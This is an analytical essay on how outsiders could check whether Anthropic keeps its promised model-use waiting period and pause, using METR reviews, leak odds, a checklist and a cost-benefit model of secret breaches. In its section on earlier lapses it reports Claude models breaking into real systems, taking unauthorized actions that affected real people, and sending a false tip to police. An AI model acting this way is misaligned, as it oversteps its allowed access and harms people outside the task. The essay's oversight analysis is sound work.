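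Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on the main benchmark measure had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

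Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

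Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it would also apply to records of a secret breach, which would reveal how Anthropic uses a new model to build the next one.

Earlier METR reports had fewer gaps. In the spring, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Anthropic seems to be more open about whether its models misbehave than about how fast it develops them, which is what the waiting period concerns.

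METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey Anthropic cited had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR would probably say so publicly if it found that Anthropic had ignored the waiting period.

### How outsiders learned about the acceleration threshold

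The RSP's threshold for AI-accelerated progress illustrates how long an important fact can stay inside the company. The August Risk Report covered models as they stood on 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

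METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Using figures from the private version of the risk report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

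Outsiders learned that Anthropic had met the threshold five days later, from the amendment to its prospectus, nine days before the shares began trading.

Anthropic may have changed its mind in the autumn as evidence built up. METR's review may have pushed it, or its lawyers may have worried about leaving an important fact out of a document for investors. Whatever the reason, 118 days passed between the date the August report covered and the announcement, more than eight times the length of the waiting period.

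The public August report gave one side of a close call and left out most of the doubt, though nothing in it was false. Anthropic could likewise say that it had observed the waiting period for every model that advanced the frontier. That could be literally true if the company had privately decided that its latest model did not advance the frontier.

### What public documents can reveal

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only every three to six months, so a waiting period could begin and end long before the next one. The reports are still a natural place to give the relevant dates, since the August edition has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal use. But this doesn't oblige the company to mention a promise from an essay.

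External reviewers can make the reports more reliable. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report. METR could therefore judge whether the redactions hid anything important. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, so the company can no longer pick a friendly reviewer on its own.

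A model's release date shows only that the model existed by then. The technical report released with the model, usually called a system card, may say more about earlier testing. METR, an outside tester, also tests some models before release, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If a tester received a finished model on a certain day, training must have ended by then. A few such dates could show whether Anthropic's account of its schedule was possible, but could hardly show whether it had waited 14 days.

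Changes to the RSP are easier to follow than changes to Amodei's essay, because Anthropic keeps a dated list of RSP versions online, with marked-up copies of most of the recent ones. A small edit to the waiting period in the essay could pass unnoticed unless somebody had saved a copy.

Statements to shareholders have been surprisingly informative. Anthropic disclosed the delay in pretraining in its prospectus eleven days before Amodei's essay mentioned it, and announced the threshold in the amendment. A company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits, so its lawyers have a reason to insist on disclosure in filings that doesn't apply to blog posts. But four days of early research would probably be too minor to require disclosure. A filing is more likely to expose a lie indirectly, for instance if its account of the training schedule contradicts what Anthropic has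 told the public.

### Leaks

For most kinds of breach, the public would probably hear first from an employee. The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of telling a journalist within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 3% if 30 people know (1 − 0.999^30) and about 26% if 300 know.

The 0.1% is a guess, and people do not decide independently whether to speak. One resignation can encourage others to come forward, and a warning from management can silence a whole team. The arithmetic still shows why a small group could hide a few early experiments much more easily than Anthropic could hide a large pretraining run.

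Anthropic's staff have kept a big secret before. Many of them knew more than a year in advance that the company might replace the RSP. They may have felt less need to speak about a plan than they would about a broken promise. But they would also have a reason to stay quiet about a breach, because they own valuable shares and a scandal might lower the price.

Employees can report problems inside the company instead. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting noncompliance with the RSP, which forbids retaliation, adds reporting channels and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. The waiting period is not part of the RSP, so a researcher who saw a new model in use on day 10 might not know whether the policy applied. The simplest remedy would be for Anthropic to state that the policy covers the waiting period.

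### How earlier shortfalls came to light

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow its own policy, which it had found in a review of the policy's first year. It finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required it to do so. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one subject were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

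An outsider would have needed Anthropic's internal schedule to notice that a test was three days late. Cutting a wait short by four days is a very similar lapse, so Anthropic's admission of the late test is mildly encouraging. But Anthropic considered all these shortfalls minor, and admitting them did it little harm. It also responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests to six months.

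Outside readers spotted the policy changes of spring 2025 because the texts were public. Anthropic's online list describes the March version as "minor updates" and doesn't mention that Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests in advance. The list has no marked-up copy of that version, so readers had to compare the old and new policies themselves. The May entry does explain the change to ASL-3 security, though it calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

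Anthropic found one of its 2026 security incidents while preparing for an outside review. In July it had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have looked at those records without METR's review.

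The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had run the tests, so it had the records and did not have to wait for Anthropic to disclose anything.

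But having the evidence is not always enough. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had the tip, but it was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic was not trying to hide anything during that time. A deliberate breach on its own computers, rather than on someone else's website, could stay hidden far longer.

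In all these cases, somebody went looking or the evidence was already outside the company. A breach of the waiting period might meet neither condition. The record includes only lapses that somebody found, so the five known ones could be nearly all of Anthropic's lapses or a small fraction. The cases do show that complete logs, public texts, and an outside reviewer whose requests force the company to search its own files help bring lapses to light.

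### A checklist for an observer

1. Before the next frontier model exists, ask Anthropic when the 14 days begin, whether late checkpoints count, which models "advance the frontier" and who decides what is capabilities research. Keep a dated copy of the answers and of Amodei's essay.
2. Ask METR and Accenture whether they can see the date training ended and the logs of internal use, and whether they are checking the wait at all. The auditors that the White House Accord requires could be asked the same thing.
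3. For each new model, ask an evaluator for a one-line public statement that Anthropic did or did not wait 14 days. This should be possible without revealing anything commercially sensitive. If Anthropic blocks it, find out why.
4. Record when staff, outside testers and customers each got access to the model, and see whether the dates fit Anthropic's account.
5. In January, ask whether pretraining has begun, and on what day. Be suspicious of a newly pretrained model that goes on sale within a month or two.
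6. When Anthropic resumes general releases, ask what improved in the classifiers and how it measured the improvement. Look for independent tests against the earlier version.
7. Read the redaction statement in a METR report before the findings. Check whether METR thinks the public Risk Report gives the same impression as the private one.
8. Compare every new version of the RSP with the previous one, line by line, instead of relying on Anthropic's summary of the changes.
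9. Search each filing to shareholders for statements about training schedules, thresholds and delays, and compare them with what Anthropic has said elsewhere.
10. If an employee alleges a breach, find out whether that person could have seen the logs, and ask Anthropic about the specific model and dates. A general statement that it takes its commitments seriously is not a denial.

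## Weighing the cost of a breach against the cost of a halt

If a promised halt became expensive, Anthropic could keep its promise, break it secretly or withdraw it openly. A simple formula compares the first two choices.

Let H be the amount Anthropic would lose by halting, L the amount it would lose if people learned that it had secretly carried on, and p the chance that they would learn it. A secret breach saves H for certain and costs L with probability p, so on money alone, fear for its reputation deters the company only if p × L is greater than H. If people have a one-in-four chance of finding out, exposure must cost more than four times as much as the halt to deter a breach.

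### Two worked cases

Both cases assume revenue of $67.2 billion a year, four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Anthropic reported to investors, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn* (Dina, 2026). The later figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) would raise the annual total to $67.8 billion. The difference hardly matters because the results are also given as percentages of revenue.

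If a six-month halt costs 15% of a year's revenue, or $10.1 billion, and a secret breach has a 50% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost more than $20.2 billion (10.1 ÷ 0.5), or 30% of a year's revenue, to deter the breach. The 15% is an assumption toward the low end of the earlier estimates for six months without new models, which range from 11% to 29% of a year's sales.

Anthropic could afford to lose $10.1 billion, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, so the halt would cost as much as the company earns in a year before stock-based pay and some charitable charges. Its computing bills would also continue. Cirrone and Chu (2026) write in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the share sale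 covers the first year of computing costs, while payments on deals that Anthropic cannot cancel come due over years and decades.

Suppose the 14-day waiting period costs 1% of a year's revenue, or $0.67 billion, and a breach has a 30% chance of being discovered. Waiting is cheaper on average if a discovered breach would cost Anthropic more than $2.2 billion, or 3.3% of a year's revenue.

Nobody knows what the wait costs, but sales growth gives a rough upper limit. If sales grow by 10% a month, as one analyst estimated for November, a company set back two weeks sells about 4.3% less at any given time than it otherwise would. The wait should cost much less than that, because it restricts only one use of one model.

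The earlier figures for customers, governments and staff give two different estimates of L. If customers still trust Anthropic with their data, the most likely loss is about 1.2% of a year's revenue, and the highest is about 4.4%. If customers and staff decide that a company that lied about pausing would lie to them too, and a hostile administration also acts against the company, the loss is between 5% and 26%. Neither estimate includes lost influence on policy, which has no market price.

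In the first case, even the worst reaction falls short of the 30% needed. In the second, a severe reaction would deter Anthropic, but a mild one, which is most likely, would not.

### Which assumptions change the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how much exposure would have to cost, as a share of a year's revenue, to deter a quiet breach. The figures in brackets are the new assumptions, first for the halt and then for the wait.

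| Assumption | Six-month halt | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked cases | 30% | 3.3% |
| Halting costs less (11%; 0.2%) | 22% | 0.7% |
| Halting costs more (29%; 4.3%) | 58% | 14% |
| Discovery is less likely (30%; 10%) | 50% | 10% |
| Discovery is more likely (70%; 40%) | 21% | 2.5% |

For the six-month halt, changing any single assumption would still leave the loss needed to deter a breach far above what a mild reaction would cause. Even if discovery were certain, the loss would have to be at least 15%, because exposure must cost as much as the halt to deter a breach. Anthropic would be deterred only if the reaction were close to the worst estimate and either the halt cost less or discovery were more likely than in the worked case.

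L matters most for the wait. A loss of 1.2% exceeds the threshold in only one of the five rows, while a loss of 26% exceeds it in all of them. The other two assumptions matter mainly if the loss is between those two figures.

The formula also assumes that Anthropic keeps everything it saved by cheating, which might not hold in a long halt. If someone exposed the breach three months into a six-month halt, public pressure could force Anthropic to stop for the remaining three, and it would then pay half the cost of the halt as well as L. The bar would fall from 30% to 22.5%, which is within the range of a severe reaction.

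Repeated cheating raises the loss needed to make breaking the promise unprofitable. Suppose Anthropic trains four frontier models in a year and ignores the wait each time, with a 30% chance of discovery on each occasion. It saves 4% of revenue and has a 76% chance of exposure (1 − 0.7^4), so exposure would have to cost it more than about 5.3% of revenue to outweigh the savings. The threshold rises because the savings add up, while the company can lose the same reputation only once. People might, however, punish four breaches more harshly than one.

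Customers could also raise L. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice when promised protections materially change, a right to a remedy and, where possible, a right to end the contract. If large buyers had such terms for pause commitments, the loss would no longer depend on how offended they felt. There is no sign that any of them has asked for this.

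### Withdrawing the promise openly

Let R be the cost of openly revising the promise. Everyone learns of an open revision, so R isn't multiplied by a chance of discovery. A company that cares only about money picks the choice with the lowest cost among H, p × L and R. Sales after February 2026 suggest that R is between 0 and 1% of a year's revenue. The next table compares the three choices under the assumptions of the worked cases.

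| Choice | Six-month halt | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise (H) | 15% | 1% |
| Break it secretly, mild reaction (p × 1.2%) | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Break it secretly, worst reaction (p × 26%) | 13% | 7.8% |
| Revise it openly (R) | 0 to 1% | 0 to 1% |

These numbers support the argument that fear for its reputation deters Anthropic from breaking a promise secretly more than from abandoning it openly. A company that wants to avoid a six-month halt can openly abandon its promise and lose 1% of revenue or less, so it would be foolish to break the promise secretly and risk losing 26%.

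The financial deterrent against breaking a promise in secret is weaker when the promise is hard to check. Suppose an open revision costs 0.5% of revenue. If a secret breach has a 50% chance of discovery, it is more expensive on average than an open revision whenever exposure would cost more than 1% of revenue. For the waiting period, the promise Anthropic could most easily break in secret, the low estimate of that chance is 10%, so exposure would have to cost more than 5%.

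Breaking a promise could also harm Anthropic much more next time. Writing as thezvi in April, Mowshowitz argued that the damage from walking back a promise depends on the circumstances, and he thought it especially bad to change the policy quietly just before a release. Announcing a reversal just as a halt was about to begin would probably harm Anthropic more than February's announcement did.

A record of revisions might make a breach more damaging or less. The April post quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, and that the RSP later served as the reassurance but "too has caved". Someone who has been disappointed twice has little trust left to lose. Legislators and shareholders who have only recently begun to pay attention might react more strongly to a third case.

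Better detection would therefore make a quiet breach more expensive, but it might not make Anthropic halt, because the company could revise the promise openly instead. Anthropic would halt only if the cost of an open revision (R) exceeded the cost of halting (H). For the six-month halt, R would have to be more than 15% of revenue, at least 15 times what the February evidence suggests. For the wait, R would have to be more than 1%, which is just outside the estimated range.

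### Gains from halting and losses that last

Keeping a promise can earn trust as well as preserve it, and any resulting gain in business reduces the net cost of the halt. Even a small gain would greatly reduce the net cost of the waiting period. If observing it brought Anthropic $0.5 billion in extra business, the net cost would fall to about $0.17 billion. The loss needed to deter a breach would then fall to about 0.9% of revenue, so even a mild reaction would be enough.

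It is unclear who would provide this gain. Safety advocates have the most trust to regain, but few of them buy much from Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some users dislike delays. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) takes its headline from someone who replied to Amodei's announcement hoping Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI. Angry replies on social media are a poor sample of customers, but they are a reason not to assume that a pause is popular.

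Losses can also last longer than a year. If customers who left stayed away for three years, losing 1.1% of revenue each year would be enough to deter a breach of the waiting period, and a mild reaction would just about cause that loss. Lasting losses would do less to deter a breach of a six-month halt, because the halt would have lasting costs too.

In theory, the share price reflects all these future losses. At a market value of $1.3 trillion, a 1% fall is $13 billion, more than the assumed cost of the six-month halt. A fair comparison would also include the halt's effect on the share price, which nobody knows.

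Anthropic's share price has swung widely for reasons unrelated to a broken promise, and these swings would hide a moderate loss of trust, just as they would have hidden any effect of Amodei's essay. 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价跌幅一度扩大至13.6% 市值失守1万亿美元关口* (2026) reports that the shares fell by as much as 13.6% in one day in late November. РБК's *Капитализация Anthropic впервые после рекордного IPO упала ниже $1 трлн* (2026) attributes the drop in market value below $1 trillion to doubts about whether Anthropic could meet its obligations. By 3 December the shares had reached a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

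### If rivals pause too

A joint pause makes halting much less damaging, but it still leaves a temptation to cheat. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cut a new model's lead from 16 weeks to ten if Anthropic waited alone, but left it at 16 if every developer waited. If Anthropic cheated while the others waited, its lead would grow to 22 weeks. Cheating gains six weeks in either case, so H, measured against carrying on, is the same.

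A joint pause makes it less attractive for Anthropic to revise its promise openly, because rivals would resume work as soon as it announced it was leaving, and Anthropic would be back to a 16-week lead. It would have to cheat in secret to gain anything. Verification therefore matters more in a joint pause than in a unilateral one, though rivals would also have a strong reason to watch each other.

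No joint pause exists yet. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems can become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic is waiting while at least one major rival advertises self-improvement, which the wait is meant to slow.

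### What the leaders believe

Anthropic's leaders say they care about more than money. In September Amodei wrote that they had tried to put "prudence over profit". They can also point to a costly decision. Open Magazine's *Anthropic: The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First* (2026) reports that the founders kept Claude from the public before ChatGPT appeared because they feared starting a race, and that they have told investors they are prepared to make such a decision again. Few people had heard of Claude when they held it back, so the decision is evidence more of conviction than of concern for reputation.

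The formula can show how strong such convictions would have to be. Suppose that exposure would make the company lose 1.2% of its revenue, or $0.8 billion, and its influence over AI policy. Amodei would have to value that influence at about $1.4 billion to be deterred from breaking the waiting period, and at about $19 billion to be deterred from breaking the six-month halt. The smaller sum is plausible, but the larger one is nearly two years of adjusted operating profit.

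Leaders who sincerely believe Anthropic's February argument against stopping alone may also feel justified in breaking a promise to pause, because they will see a halt as harmful to the world as well as to the company.

They also do not decide alone. Sharma describes a delayed launch in which the safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. He suggests that before approving any launch, boards have the finance chief model a 90-day delay to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. A company that has budgeted for a delay is less likely to find out during one that it cannot afford it.

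### Harm to the public

H and L count only Anthropic's own losses. Suppose that ignoring the waiting period added a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm would be $1 billion, more than the $0.67 billion saved, so the breach would leave the world worse off. Anthropic could still gain from it if the company expected to pay only a tenth of the damage.

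Anthropic's own filing supports the idea that others would bear much of the cost. The company warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that legal liability is necessary but not enough. A court cannot collect more than a company is worth, or anything at all after a large enough catastrophe.

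Anthropic would likewise not bear all the reputational damage from an accident it caused. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes a warning in the prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt Anthropic. By the same logic, an accident caused by Anthropic would reduce trust in its rivals, including those that had kept their promises.

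### Whether distrust would spread

Those who think reputation would hold Anthropic to its promises have a good case when it comes to the waiting period, because waiting costs little. Anthropic relies partly on its reputation for keeping its word to sell products, recruit staff and lobby governments, so one exposed lie could hurt all three for years. The risk of discovery also continues after the first year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes lasting access for outsiders, and the logs might last too. If the chance of discovery is 30% each year, it is 66% over three years, which reduces the loss needed to make a breach unprofitable from 3.3% of revenue to 1.5%. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining by six weeks without an incident forcing it to, although Semafor reported that its chief executive had suggested in February that no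 company could slow down alone.

Doubters point to what happened when promises became inconvenient. Anthropic withdrew its broadest one, and its sales more than doubled in the next quarter. Many of the people who cared most had already stopped trusting it, and most customers hadn't bought its product because of the promise. In the April post, Mowshowitz concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He places more hope in a company taking a stand today than in its promise to take one later. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

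The two sides differ mainly over whether distrust would spread. Believers assume that a bank or a recruit who learned that Anthropic had lied about a pause would doubt its other assurances, including those about their own data or work. Doubters assume that people would keep these matters separate, as customers apparently did in February, though Anthropic had not lied to them then. Exposure costs 5% to 26% of a year's revenue if distrust spreads and about 1% if it doesn't. The bar for the 14-day wait is 3.3%, so whether a quiet breach pays depends on whether distrust spreads. For a six-month halt, this probably makes no difference, because the bar is 30% and Anthropic could revise the promise openly for far less.
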